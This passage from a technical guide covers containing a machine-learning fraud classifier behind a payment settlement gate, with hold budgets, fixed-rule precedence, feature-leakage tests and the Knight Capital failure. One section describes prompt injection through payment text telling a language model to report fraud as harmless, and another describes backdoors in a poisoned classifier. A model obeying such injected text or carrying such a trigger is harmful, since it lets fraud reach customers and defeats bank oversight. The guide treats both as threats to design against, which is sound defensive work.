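| Score | Integer | 0 to 1,000,000, in millionths |
| Model version | Text of fixed length | A version that staff have approved |
| Timestamp | Time in UTC, to the millisecond | A time between the request and its deadline |

Scores are expressed as whole numbers of millionths, so 0.03 appears as 30,000. This avoids a problem with the usual format for decimals, which includes a special value called "not a number" for results such as zero divided by zero. Any test of whether this value is at or above a threshold returns false, so a gate that held payments only when the score was at least 0.01 would release a payment with this value as its score.

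The request number prevents the gate from applying a late answer to the wrong payment. The model version reveals when an old model was left running by mistake or a vendor updated the model without announcing it. It does not protect against an attacker who controls the server, because the attacker can report any approved version.

The gate should log the features, the response and its own verdict. KONTOGRAPH keeps a similar log in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that staff can find the first entry someone has altered. In KONTOGRAPH, the process that runs the model writes the log. In an isolated design, the gate should write it, because an attacker who controls the process that writes the log can enter false records from the start.

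### What to leave out

Account credentials, such as passwords and login tokens, do not help a model estimate fraud. If they reached the classifier's server, an attacker with access to it could log in as the customer and order a payment through the bank's normal channel, even with the server isolated from the ledger.

If the model received destination fields, such as the payee's name and account number, an attacker could build a back door into it. A poisoned or compromised classifier could give every payment to one particular account a score of zero. The model could also memorise past mule accounts, which the gate's fixed rules already block. The feature service can withhold the account number and still give the classifier useful information about the payee, by calculating how many customers have recently started paying that account.

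Leaving out the destination makes a back door harder to use but does not rule it out. Accomplices could agree to send €487 at three in the morning from accounts of a certain age, and the model could recognise that combination. Rounding amounts to whole euros and times to whole hours leaves fewer combinations to use as signals, but also removes some detail.

The request to the model should contain no free text, such as the message a customer adds to a transfer, because the gate cannot check text against a numerical range and the text can contain names, medical details or other personal information. The response should contain no free text either, even as an explanation for staff, because generated text can be wrong. KONTOGRAPH, which drafts sentences for reports to the authorities, once stated that an alert rested on "0 related payment(s)". Abolfadl traced the fault to a template for naming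 specific transactions, which the program also used when it had none to name. Instead of relying on a written explanation, analysts can check the ten feature values in the gate's log against the account.

### If a language model must read payment text

Some signs of fraud appear only in the text, such as "transfer to safe account" or "fee to release tax refund". A language model can detect these, but a fraudster can also have the victim paste in instructions for the model to report the payment as harmless, an attack called prompt injection. Burhan and colleagues cite this attack as a reason to bar FST Pay's language model from the ledger. A designer should assume that some of these attacks will succeed.

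The language model therefore needs to run in an isolated process, without tools or memory of earlier payments. It receives only the text and must return one of three codes: 0 for no sign of deception, 1 for a possible sign and 2 for a strong sign. The gate discards any other answer. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a similar division for AI agents whose actions carry financial risk. In that design, the language model proposes an action, and fixed code parses it, puts it into a standard form, prices its risk, and either executes it or replaces it with a weaker action.

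The code could become an eleventh feature of the classifier, but a 0 might then lower the score of a payment that otherwise looks suspicious. It is safer for the gate to treat the text check as a separate recommendation:

final = max(rules, min(max(model, text), hold))

Here "text" means hold if the code is 2 and release otherwise. A successful prompt injection therefore gives the payment the same outcome it would have had without the language model. The extra holds count towards the same hold budget. The institution also has to protect the personal information in the text, which the original interface kept out.

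### How features go wrong inside a sound boundary

Isolating the model does not make the ten values correct, and the gate's range checks will miss most errors because a wrong value usually looks plausible.

Leakage is a common error in which training data contain information that was not available when the payment took place. Suppose 12 customers pay a new mule account on the same day. If the training program counts first-time payers up to midnight, all 12 payments have a count of 12. On the live system, the first payment has a count of 0 because the others have not happened yet. The model therefore performs very well in tests but misses the early payments on the live system.

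Another error arises when engineers write the same calculation twice, once for training on old records and once for live payments. One program might count transfers over the past 24 hours, while the other counts them since midnight. If a customer sent five transfers in the evening and orders another at half past midnight, the first program counts 5 and the second counts 0.

The data can also be stale. If the feed of account records stops at noon, a thief who starts emptying an account at two o'clock still appears to have sent nothing. The last feature in the sample interface guards against this by letting the gate treat the score as missing when the data are more than, say, five minutes old.

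### How KONTOGRAPH tests its features

KONTOGRAPH addresses leakage and mismatched calculations by defining each of its 29 features only once. Software then translates the definition into three programs: a query for historical records, a query for streaming data and a calculator for live payments. For a payment at time t and a window of length W, the definition includes an earlier payment h only if

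t − W ≤ time of h < t

This excludes the payment itself and anything that happens in the same millisecond.

Abolfadl checks the result with property-based tests, in which a program generates many random sequences of payments and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. The first test calculates every feature with both the historical and the live program and fails if any value differs. The second replaces every payment at or after time t with a different one and fails if any value calculated before t changes. It therefore catches a leak without anyone having to guess the cause. In symbols, for a feature f, a payment e at time t and the full set of payments E, the rule is

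f(e, E) = f(e, {e′ ∈ E : time of e′ < t})

The tests found three faults that code reviewers had missed. The historical query counted one earlier payment instead of none for an account's first payment. The live program mixed up the payments an account had sent with those it had received. A running total could not exclude payments from the same millisecond as the payment being scored.

According to Abolfadl, all three errors would have made the model look better than it was, but he does not report by how much. Only the third is clearly a leak, and the other two are ordinary miscalculations. The tests cannot catch a mistake in the definition, because all three programs come from it. If an engineer writes 30 days where 7 was intended, the programs will agree on the wrong value. The tests also cannot detect a feed that has stopped.

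Training labels must also be restricted by time. KONTOGRAPH uses an investigator's verdict only if the investigator reached it before the training cut-off. Otherwise the model would learn from fraud reports that did not exist at the cut-off.

### A file conversion that raised alerts by 12%

Abolfadl also converted the finished model to ONNX, a common file format that lets a model run in different software. He compared the two versions on 303,129 simulated payments. The average score changed by only 0.000000074, small enough that the copy would normally count as faithful. But 774 decisions (0.26%) changed, and alerts rose 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232.

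The original software adds up the decision trees' outputs with 64-bit numbers, while the ONNX version uses 32-bit numbers and rounds more coarsely. The alert threshold was 0.000398, low enough for the rounding to push scores across it. The rise in alerts equals the number of changed decisions, so every change added an alert. This is probably because tree models give many payments exactly the same score, and one such group lay just below the threshold.

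The same proportional increase would add about 28 flags a day to the 230 in the running example, even though nobody had retrained the model or changed the threshold. The published performance figures would still describe the old version. Abolfadl concludes that a conversion counts as a model change until someone has compared decisions at the threshold in use. In the sample interface, the converted file should therefore have its own model version, which the gate rejects until staff have made that comparison.

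### What fewer features cost in detection

Project Hertha gives a rough idea of how much less a model detects when it has little data. The BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England simulated a year of retail payments, with 308 million transactions, 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 2,000 money-laundering schemes. Some models used all the data a bank has on its own customers, across every payment method. Others used what the payment system's operator could see: the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the sender and receiver. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it scored as riskiest.

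| Illicit accounts found | Banks | Payment system operator | Banks using the operator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator's model used only a handful of data fields and found 39% of illicit accounts, compared with 44% for the banks. If a small interface reduced detection by the same proportion in the running example, the classifier would catch about 53% of the remaining frauds instead of 60%. The institution would miss three or four more frauds a day, worth about €7,000.

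The real loss in detection performance could be larger, because the operator could follow money across all eight banks, which a single bank cannot do. This partly made up for the missing customer data. The operator did much worse on schemes that involved few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. The simulation also left out business accounts and measured the detection of laundering accounts, not of individual fraudulent payments.

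In the last column, the banks used the operator's risk score as one more feature in their own models. A single number can therefore give the classifier information about a whole network of payments without sending it any account numbers. The institution in the running example could add such a score to its interface if its payment system offered one. The score would carry the same risk of shared errors as a vendor's model.

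Labelled examples improved detection far more than extra fields did. On the operator's data, models trained with confirmed past cases found 39% of illicit accounts, while those trained without them found 6%. An institution with limited staff may gain more from confirming which past payments were fraudulent than from giving the model access to more customer data.

KONTOGRAPH provides an ablation study, which compares versions of a model with and without particular parts. Abolfadl started with gradient-boosted trees using the 29 features and added information about which accounts pay each other. The test data contained 44 confirmed cases:

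| Model | PR-AUC | Cases caught at 200 alerts a day | Expected cost per 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 features | 0.0053 | 40 of 44 | €20,459 |
| With a fixed map of payments between accounts | 0.0144 | 35 of 44 | €53,529 |
| With a network model that follows payments over time | 0.0734 | 34 of 44 | €21,627 |
| With a memory for each account as well | 0.1717 | 40 of 44 | €19,997 |

The full model's PR-AUC is 32 times that of the simplest model, which leaves out the network information. But at the number of alerts that staff could review, both models caught 40 cases, and the full model reduced the expected cost by only about 2%. PR-AUC averages over every threshold, while an institution uses one. The map of payments nearly tripled PR-AUC but led to a much higher cost.

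These results are weak evidence about real banks. The payments are simulated, 44 cases are too few to distinguish reliably between the mid-ranked models, and only 14.5% of the criminal payments in the full dataset had a confirmed label. A case could be confirmed only if a simulated set of older rules had flagged it, so the test may favour simple features that resemble those rules. The study also adds information to 29 features and does not show how much performance would be lost by cutting them to ten.

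An institution can measure that cost on its own past payments. It can train one model with every available feature and another with only the ten in the interface, set both to flag 230 payments a day, and count the frauds that only the larger model catches. At €2,000 per fraud, a feature that helps the model catch one more fraud every ten days saves about €200 a day. Staff can weigh that saving against the personal data the feature exposes and how much easier it makes it for fraudsters to manipulate the score.

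### What isolation cannot do

A perfectly isolated model can still return a wrong score, so the missed frauds and false flags in the running example remain. The Clark–Wilson rules do not help with the missed frauds either, because a transfer to a criminal debits one account and credits another as correctly as any other transfer.

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) distinguishes between what a blockchain contract can enforce, what it can only record as a signed claim, and what is left to human judgement. Similarly, a settlement gate can enforce that a score lies between 0 and 1,000,000, and a digital signature can show which server sent it, but neither check can establish whether the score is right for the payment.

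The controls around a classifier mostly change who its errors affect. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) derives this result for systems that sort security alerts. For a fixed classifier, reported risk can fall because more cases go to people or because vaguer answers count as correct, while the underlying errors remain. In the running example, the gate holds a falsely flagged payment instead of refusing it, which spares the customer a rejection but gives an analyst another case to review.

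Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that seem logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system. If an attacker on the isolated server gave every payment the highest score, the gate would accept every response, because each would still have the right format, an approved model version and a valid timestamp.

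## Set caps on the number, value and duration of model-triggered holds

The institution needs a cap on holds that stays the same whatever the model returns. Raising the threshold does not help if the model gives every payment the highest score, because a score of 1 triggers a hold at a threshold of 0.99 as well as at 0.01.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose both kinds of control for financial AI agents and keep them separate. Their confidence control sends a transaction to a person when a signal from inside the model shows unusually low confidence. The signal could be, for instance, how far the transaction lies from the data used to validate the model. They prefer this signal to the fraud score because criminals can vary their payments, watch which ones pass and work out where the score's boundary lies.

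Such a signal cannot replace a ceiling, for the same reasons that apply to waivers. The model may be wrong even when its confidence is high, and an attacker with access to its server could fake both the signal and the score.

### Limit each action and the total

Aldridge and Krawciw call their ceiling "bounded action authority". They designed it for agents that deal with customers, for example by paying refunds or changing credit limits. Each action a has a size v(a), usually an amount of money. For actions without a price, such as suspending an account, the institution assigns a severity. Agent s may act alone only if

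v(a) ≤ κ(s)

where κ(s) is the agent's ceiling for a single action. Anything larger goes to a person for approval. The ceiling should be lower for an agent that carries out actions itself than for one that drafts them for someone to confirm.

This rule leaves the total open. With a ceiling of €2,000, an agent could pay 1,000 refunds of €1,900 each and give away €1.9 million. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore add a second ceiling K(s) on the sum over a rolling window of length Δ:

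Σ v(a) ≤ K(s), for all actions a between t − Δ and t

An agent that breaches its limit loses the power to act alone until people have reviewed what happened. Where several agents depend on the same vendor's model, the institution should also monitor their combined total, because one faulty update could affect them all. Aldridge and Krawciw have not tested this proposed design. A gate that applies it should calculate the total before each action, so that the last action cannot push the total past the limit.

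Holds need a limit on number as well as on value. Five hundred holds on payments of €20 tie up only €10,000 but inconvenience up to 500 customers. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines limits for trading agents on order size, the share of a portfolio in one position, gross and net exposure, daily loss, and the number of orders in a period.

### Knight Capital had a limit that stopped nothing

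On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that did not involve machine learning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Engineers had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on that function.

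The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but engineers had moved its share counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so it no longer stopped. When 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the server kept sending new orders. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 397 million shares, or about 100 shares per trade. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

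No sensible cap on the size of a single order would have stopped trades of 100 shares. Knight limited the price of each order, but not for orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected. Staff saw the positions growing, but the limit was not connected to the program sending the orders and did not appear on the monitoring screen. The positions grew by about $150 million a minute on average, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

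Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. While the orders were going out, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

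The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits in total. The controls must also be reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders by checking for duplicates and for prices or sizes that exceed set limits, either order by order or over a short period. The SEC found that Knight had violated both requirements. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

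The gate itself has to keep count of the hold budget, checking and updating it in one indivisible step before each hold, as with the bank's payment cap described earlier. Showing the budget only on a dashboard would repeat Knight's mistake.

### Size the hold budget

On a normal day, the classifier in the running example flags about 30 frauds and 200 honest payments. Transfers in general average €500, but a model that treats unusually large amounts as suspicious will flag larger payments than average. It is safer to plan for €2,000 per hold, or €460,000 a day. A daily budget of 500 payments and €1 million is then roughly double the expected number and value of holds.

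Random variation alone will almost never use that up. If flags arrive independently, the daily number typically varies by about 15 (the square root of 230). Even a month-end with twice the usual number of payments would produce only about 460 flags. An alarm at 300 on an ordinary day would therefore give staff early warning with few false alarms.

| What the model does | Holds per day without a budget | Holds per day with the budget | Fraud released per day with the budget |
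|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | about 230 | about 230 | €40,000 |
| Flags every payment | 100,000 | 500 | about €100,000 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | €100,000 |

If the model flags every payment, the budget limits holds to 500 payments, or 0.5% of the day's total. Five hundred average payments are worth €250,000, but an attacker who picked large ones could reach the €1 million limit, which is 2% of the day's value. In the earlier cost comparison, this budget cuts the daily cost of the worst possible model from 104,900H to at most 5,450H, where H is the cost of a needless hold. That maximum is about 10% more than the cost of having no model.

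A hold budget cannot limit losses from fraud the model fails to flag. In the last row, the model flags nothing, so 30 more frauds pass, worth an expected €60,000 a day, and none of the budget is used, whatever its size.

The budget also has to match the number of reviewers. At ten minutes a review, 230 holds take about 38 hours of work and 500 take about 83. If each analyst spends seven hours a day on reviews, the institution needs six analysts on a normal day and twelve on the worst day the budget allows. With only six, it could cut the budget to about 250 holds, but that leaves almost no room for a busy day. Otherwise it has to find more reviewers at short notice or accept that some holds will end without a review.

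### Choose when a hold expires

The law sets the longest permissible hold, but a shorter limit reduces the harm a bad model can cause. If the model can place 500 holds a day, a two-hour limit keeps the total delay across all customers to at most 1,000 hours a day, compared with 12,000 under a 24-hour limit. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* includes oversight latency, the delay before a person can intervene, in its description of an agent's authority, along with the size and reversibility of the agent's actions.

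If the hold is too short, however, analysts will not reach the payment in time. Each hold that expires without a review lets through about €260 of fraud on average, because 13% of flagged payments are fraudulent and the average fraud is €2,000. Six analysts together can review 36 payments an hour. About ten flags arrive an hour on a normal day, so a two-hour hold gives them ample time while they are on duty. Holds that start at night need either a later expiry time, if the payment deadline allows one, or analysts on a night shift.

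A faulty update could use up all 500 holds within minutes. Six analysts would need nearly 14 hours to review them all. They would review only 72 in two hours, and the other 428 would expire. An additional limit of 36 new holds an hour can prevent this, but the gate would then release more flagged payments during a real burst of fraud.

When a hold expires and the gate goes back to the fixed rules, the model must not be able to hold the same payment again, because twelve two-hour holds in a row would delay it by a day. If analysts reviewed held payments oldest first, a criminal could fill the queue with harmless payments and wait for the hold on the real fraud to expire. Ranking the queue by risk score times amount makes this harder, because small decoys go to the back.

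### Divide the budget by payment size and customer

With a single budget, a few payments can use up everything. Two flagged transfers of €500,000 would exhaust the €1 million, and 500 flagged transfers of €1 would exhaust the count. Separate budgets prevent this:

| Amount of the payment | Holds per day | Total value held per day |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | 300 | €300,000 |
| Over €1,000, up to €5,000 | 180 | €500,000 |
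| Over €5,000, up to €50,000 | 20 | €200,000 |

The model cannot hold a payment above €50,000. A fixed rule sends every such payment to a person, whatever its score. These figures are illustrative, and an institution should choose its own based on the payments its model has flagged in the past. Separate budgets for each band waste some capacity. The 21st suspicious payment over €5,000 goes through even if 400 other holds are unused, unless a member of staff moves holds between bands.

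None of these limits protects an individual customer. A model that is wrong about one person could hold every payment she makes without coming near 500 holds a day. The institution could also set a limit of two holds per customer per week, but a criminal who had taken over an account could use up both holds with harmless payments and then send the fraudulent one. After the second hold, the gate can therefore respond to further flags on that account by requesting more authentication.

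### When the budget runs out

An AI agent that runs out of authority to pay refunds usually does no harm, because the money stays where it is. But once the classifier has used up its hold budget, the gate releases flagged payments that satisfy the fixed rules.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the usual remedy for an action beyond the agreed limits: the action queues for a person's approval or, if it cannot wait, is not available to the machine. A hold over the cap cannot queue, because a payment waiting for approval is already on hold.

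The right response depends on why the budget ran out, and the holds analysts have already reviewed are good evidence of the cause. On a normal day, about 6 or 7 in every 50 reviewed holds turn out to be frauds. If a faulty update raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 1%, only 1 or 2 in 50 would be frauds. In a wave of 1,000 frauds, with the classifier still catching 60%, about 37 in 50 would be. An institution could also stop acting automatically on the model's output after 50 reviewed holds in a row without a fraud. With a working model, about 1 in 1,100 sets of 50 holds would contain no frauds, assuming analysts recognise the frauds they see.

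The main drawback of a hold budget is that it restricts a good model during a fraud wave, when the model is most useful. In this example, the classifier flags 600 frauds and 200 honest payments, but the gate can hold only 500 of the 800, so about 225 detected frauds, worth €450,000 in total, go through. A manager who sees that most of the reviewed holds are frauds should be able to approve another 300 holds for the day, though this would add 50 hours of review.

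Criminals may also exhaust the budget deliberately. They could send 500 small, odd-looking payments between accounts they control in the morning, then send the fraudulent payments in the afternoon. They lose little money on these decoys, because each payment goes through once an analyst clears it or the hold expires. With the separate budgets above, decoys under €1,000 can use only 300 places, which leaves the other 200 for larger payments. If each account could take up only five places a day, the criminals would need at least 60 accounts to fill those 300. An attacker who controls the model server needs no decoys, because they can use up places by giving honest payments high scores.

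The table compares three responses to the budget running out at noon, with 50,000 payments still to come. Those payments include 25 frauds that the ordinary rules miss, 15 of which a working model would have flagged. The tighter rule holds every transfer above €1,000 to a new payee. The figures assume that 1% of honest transfers and 20 of the 25 frauds match this rule.

| Response | Honest payments delayed | Fraud released that afternoon | Suitable when |
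|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-only operation | None | €50,000 | The model is faulty |
| Tighter fixed rules | about 500 | €10,000 | Fraud is surging, or someone has exhausted the budget deliberately |
| Stop the system | about 50,000 | None | The gate or the ledger is faulty |

Under Aldridge and Krawciw's proposal, a breach of the total ceiling ends the agent's power to act alone, which here amounts to rules-only operation. That is a good default when the model is faulty, since its flags were worth little anyway. It is a poor choice when criminals exhaust the ceiling deliberately, because it gives them the period without model-triggered holds that they planned for.

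Tighter rules stop more of the fraud, but the extra holds, about 500, need another 83 hours of review. Instead of reviewing these payments, the institution could delay them automatically and ask the customers to confirm them. It must also count these delays when it sets the budget, because if high scores can exhaust the budget and trigger the tighter rules, the model can cause about 1,000 delays that day, not 500.

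The system should never stop automatically when the model reaches its cap on holds, because an attacker could then halt 50,000 payments by getting the model to give high scores to 500. Stopping is right when the system itself is sending out money or orders it should not, as at Knight Capital, where each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average.

### Charge each action against a reserve

A hold budget counts every hold of the same amount equally. In *Insuring Every Action*, by Hao-Hsuan Chen, the fixed code that prices an AI agent's actions charges each one according to the loss it might cause. The charge, c, is a cautious estimate of how much worse the action could turn out than a safe alternative, such as a draft for a person to approve. The code deducts it from a reserve that starts at B₀:

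B = B₀ − Σ c

If the remaining reserve cannot cover the next action, the agent has to take the safe alternative or ask a person. Each charge stays deducted from the reserve even if nothing goes wrong. The same principle suits the hold budget. A hold should still count against the budget after it has been reviewed, because otherwise the gate could inconvenience any number of customers in one day.

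Chen proves that, with a chosen probability, total losses never exceed the total charged, provided each charge is large enough with a stated probability. A hold budget gives a cruder guarantee but does not require an estimate of the harm from each hold. Such estimates would be hard to make because the gate has no information about which delays matter most.

Chen tested the idea in a customer-service simulation with five scenarios, including a routine refund and a fraudulent one. The losses include a penalty for refusing a legitimate request. "Authority used" is the share of the agent's proposed actions that went ahead, weighted by importance.

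| Control | Authority used | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed ceiling per action | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve of 100 | 20% | $13 |
| Reserve of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

A reserve of 700 let the agent do about as much as the fixed ceiling did and roughly halved the loss. These results come from only five invented scenarios, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how much a real company would save. The last row shows that a reserve large enough to pay for everything the agent proposes gives no protection.

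In another test, Chen replayed 360 sequences of database commands proposed by language models. With a reserve of 6,250, no destructive command went through. A reserve of 6,500 could cover the deletion of a whole table, 53% of the sequences included such a command, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. A total limit therefore also needs a ceiling on single actions, or one very harmful action may fit within it.

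The reverse problem appeared when Chen tried to evade a ceiling on single actions. The system charged 675 for a $500 refund and blocked it, because only 500 was left in the reserve. Ten coupons of $50 each fell below the ceiling, cost nothing and gave away the same $500. Chen closed the gap by adding up everything promised to one customer by one merchant within a period. For a total of E dollars, the charge became

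1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

so the ten coupons also cost 675. The system has to calculate the charge for the whole bundle before it issues the first coupon. Otherwise some of the coupons would go out before the reserve ran low.

### Insure the remaining loss

Insurance compensates the victim afterwards instead of restricting the action. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for jobs that people delegate to AI agents. The agent's fee stays in escrow and is paid out only after someone has checked the result. If the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result, as in currency trading, an underwriter can insure that money for a premium. The underwriter may also require collateral from the agent's provider, who forfeits it if the job fails in a way the policy covers.

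Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the premium only matched the expected loss, customers insured 45% of the jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When the premium was twice as high, they insured 13% and their losses fell by 24%. A 10% surcharge was enough to keep the underwriter solvent. The loss figures exclude the premiums customers paid, so customers gained less than these reductions suggest. The simulation was not calibrated to real markets.

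The underwriter did worst when it failed to recognise risks. When it treated every risky job as safe, its premiums were so low that customers insured 82% of the jobs, and its final balance fell from −1,412 to −67,483. Customers remained well protected, but the simulation assumes that an insolvent underwriter keeps paying claims.

The institution in the running example would gain little by insuring the €40,000 of fraud it misses every day. The loss is predictable, so an insurer would charge at least €40,000 a day, or €44,000 with a 10% surcharge. Cover makes more sense for a rare, larger loss, such as a model that silently stops flagging anything for two weeks and lets through another €840,000 of fraud. The insurer would need its own estimate of the risk. If it relied on the same vendor's fraud scores, the fault that caused the loss would also have made the premium too low.

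## Write the fixed rules that overrule the model

A hold budget limits how many payments the model can stop. Fixed rules govern the other decisions. These rules can conflict on the same payment, so the institution has to write down which one takes priority.

### The order of precedence

The gate in the running example could follow this short program, using the first line that applies:

```
decide(payment, score):
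  if the law forbids the payment:                       REFUSE
  if the balance is too low or it exceeds a limit:      REFUSE
  if a rule requires a person, or a check is unfinished: HOLD
  if the payment is on the time-critical list:          RELEASE
  if the score is missing:                              apply the fallback rule
  if score >= threshold and the hold budget has room:   HOLD
  otherwise:                                            RELEASE
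```

Legal prohibitions such as sanctions come first because neither the institution nor the customer can waive them. Balance and limit checks follow, including the €1,000 daily limit on transfers to new payees. The third line covers rules such as sending every transfer above €50,000 to a person.

Payments go on the time-critical list when releasing them after their deadline would not repair the harm of holding them. This line cancels only holds that the model would cause. The payment then goes back to the verdict of the other fixed rules, as it does when staff cancel a model hold. The line comes after the rules that only make verdicts stricter because it makes a verdict laxer. If it came first, the gate would release urgent payments to sanctioned companies or from empty accounts.

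The gate cannot rely on customers to mark payments as urgent, since criminals often pressure victims with false deadlines and would tell them to tick the box. A list of accounts that staff have verified in advance, such as those of the tax office and notaries, is safer. The list applies only when a deadline is close. A house purchase usually exceeds €50,000, so a person still has to check it, but a payment to a listed account can move to the front of the queue.

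These three payments each produce a conflict:

| Payment | Time-critical? | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| €900 to a company that came under sanctions this morning | Yes, because nobody has updated the list | 0.001 | Refuse: the law forbids it |
| €1,500 to a notary the customer has never paid | Yes | 0.001 | Refuse: it exceeds the limit for new payees |
| €4,000 to the tax office, which the customer pays every year | Yes, due within the hour | 0.03 | Release: the list cancels the model's hold |

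Refusing the €1,500 may cause an honest customer to miss her deadline. The institution could let her raise the limit in advance, after strong authentication. Waiving the limit automatically for urgent payments would weaken a protection that is meant to apply whatever the score.

### When the score is missing

A late or invalid answer counts as a missing score. A late high score can still alert an analyst, but it does not change the verdict.

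Suppose the model is down for an hour and payments arrive at a steady rate of about 4,200 an hour. The gate could hold all of them, switch to rules-only operation, or apply the stricter limit, which holds every transfer above €1,000 to a new payee. The figures again assume that 1% of honest transfers and 80% of frauds match the stricter limit, and that staff recognise every fraud they review.

| Response to one hour without scores | Honest payments held | Fraud released |
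|---|---|---|
| Hold every payment | about 4,200 | None |
| Rules-only operation | None | about €4,200 |
| Stricter limit | about 42 | about €800 |
| For comparison, the model working normally | about 8 | about €1,700 |

Holding everything is impractical. Six analysts who together review 36 payments an hour would need about 116 hours to clear the backlog from one hour. If these holds counted towards the hold budget, they would use up the day's 500 places in about seven minutes.

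Rules-only operation lets through only about €2,500 more fraud an hour than the working model does, but that average assumes that the outage is an accident. A criminal who can crash the model will choose when to do it and send far more frauds than usual. He may not even need a general outage. If an unusual combination of inputs makes the model return an invalid value, he can use that combination to exempt his own payments from the model while everyone else's still go through it.

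The stricter limit makes such an attack less useful because it catches most of the large payments to new accounts that the criminal wants to send, so it is the better fallback for a short outage or a single missing score. But over a full day it would hold about 1,000 honest payments, twice the hold budget. If reviewers can't keep up during a long outage, staff may have to switch to rules-only operation. The limit would also catch fewer frauds if it were permanent, since criminals would learn to send €950 at a time.

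Instant transfers cannot wait for a reviewer, so the gate can either apply the ordinary rules to them or, if the contract permits, refuse those that exceed the stricter limit.

*A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026) is stricter and requires that a timeout never post a payment. Das, an independent inventor, submitted it as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The rule concerns the component that authorises payments, but it also suits any check the gate needs before it can release money. If the sanctions service does not respond, the gate has to hold the payment. The gate can still reach a verdict without a fraud score by applying the fixed rules.

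### Check the payment again at the moment of commitment

The gate runs its rules again at commitment because the facts may have changed since the first verdict. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an AI agent that orders supplies after checking the stock, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. Any of these may change while the agent works out the order. An ordinary database transaction protects the stock figures but does not detect that someone else has revoked the certificate. Checking the certificate file for alterations does not help either, because revocation does not change the file.

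A payment has the same weakness, because the record of an analyst's decision to end a hold stays intact after the bank has withdrawn that analyst's authority. The gate therefore has to check what is true now, as well as whether its records are genuine.

He and Yu offer two standards for this check. The strict one requires every value behind the decision to be unchanged. The weaker one accepts changes if the action still satisfies all the rules under current values. The weaker standard suits payments better. If the tenant's balance falls from €2,000 to €1,900 while her €500 rent is waiting, the strict standard would reject the payment even though she still has enough money for it.

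Their prototype prevented every error they injected in a suite of 28 event sequences, and it added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each commitment. The tests did not involve a payment system, and the researchers chose the sequences to exercise the design's requirements, so the result is little evidence of how the prototype would handle faults they did not think of.

The second check also has to confirm that the payment is the one the customer authorised. Das lists several ways to misuse a valid approval, such as attaching an approval for 50.00 to a payment of 5,000.00, or keeping the amount and changing the payee. A valid signature or login token shows who sent the message, but it does not stop that sender from submitting a different payment.

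Das's remedy is a fingerprint calculated from the amount, currency, payee and payment system. The component that posts the payment recalculates the fingerprint from the live instruction and rejects the payment if the two fingerprints differ. Amounts must be in the same format for both calculations, because "150" and "150.00" would otherwise produce different fingerprints. Each approval works once and expires quickly, after ten seconds in his example, so a payment stuck in a queue cannot go out overnight on an old approval. He estimates that the checks would add 1 to 10 milliseconds, but he reports no tests in the draft.

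In the running example, the gate could carry out these steps as one indivisible database transaction:

1. Look up the order number. If an earlier attempt has used it, return the recorded result.
2. Compare the amount, currency and payee with the order the customer authorised.
3. Run the legal, balance and limit checks again on current records.
4. Reserve the money and mark the order as pending.

The gate then sends the transfer and marks it as settled when the payment system confirms it. Until then, the bank should not tell the customer that the payment has gone through.

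### Duplicate and concurrent instructions

Duplicate orders are often accidental, such as when the tenant's phone loses its connection and the app sends her rent order again. The order number works like the retry identifier described earlier, so the gate pays only once.

A crash is more dangerous. If the gate recorded a payment only after sending it, a crash between the two steps would leave no record of the transfer, and the gate would send it again after restarting. Das recommends writing the pending mark before sending the payment. After a crash, the gate finds the mark and can check with the payment system whether the transfer arrived before doing anything else.

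The institution should assign the order number when the customer authorises the payment. Das warns that a number chosen by the sender is not enough, because an attacker could keep the number and change the amount, or attach a new number to an old payment. Matching contents do not prove that an order is a duplicate either, since a customer may want to pay a friend €20 twice. When two orders match, the institution can ask her.

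As described earlier, two payments can each fit under a cap but together exceed it. This can happen when several copies of the gate run on different servers and two orders arrive at the same instant. The transaction above makes one server wait until the other has reserved its money. The limits need the same protection, or a thief could exceed the daily limit for new payees by sending many orders at once.

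### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and robots also need complex software that they cannot verify. Many use the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha's 2001 work. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) divides it into three components. A high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee. A simple safe controller can stop the machine or keep it stable. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the safe controller when danger is near.

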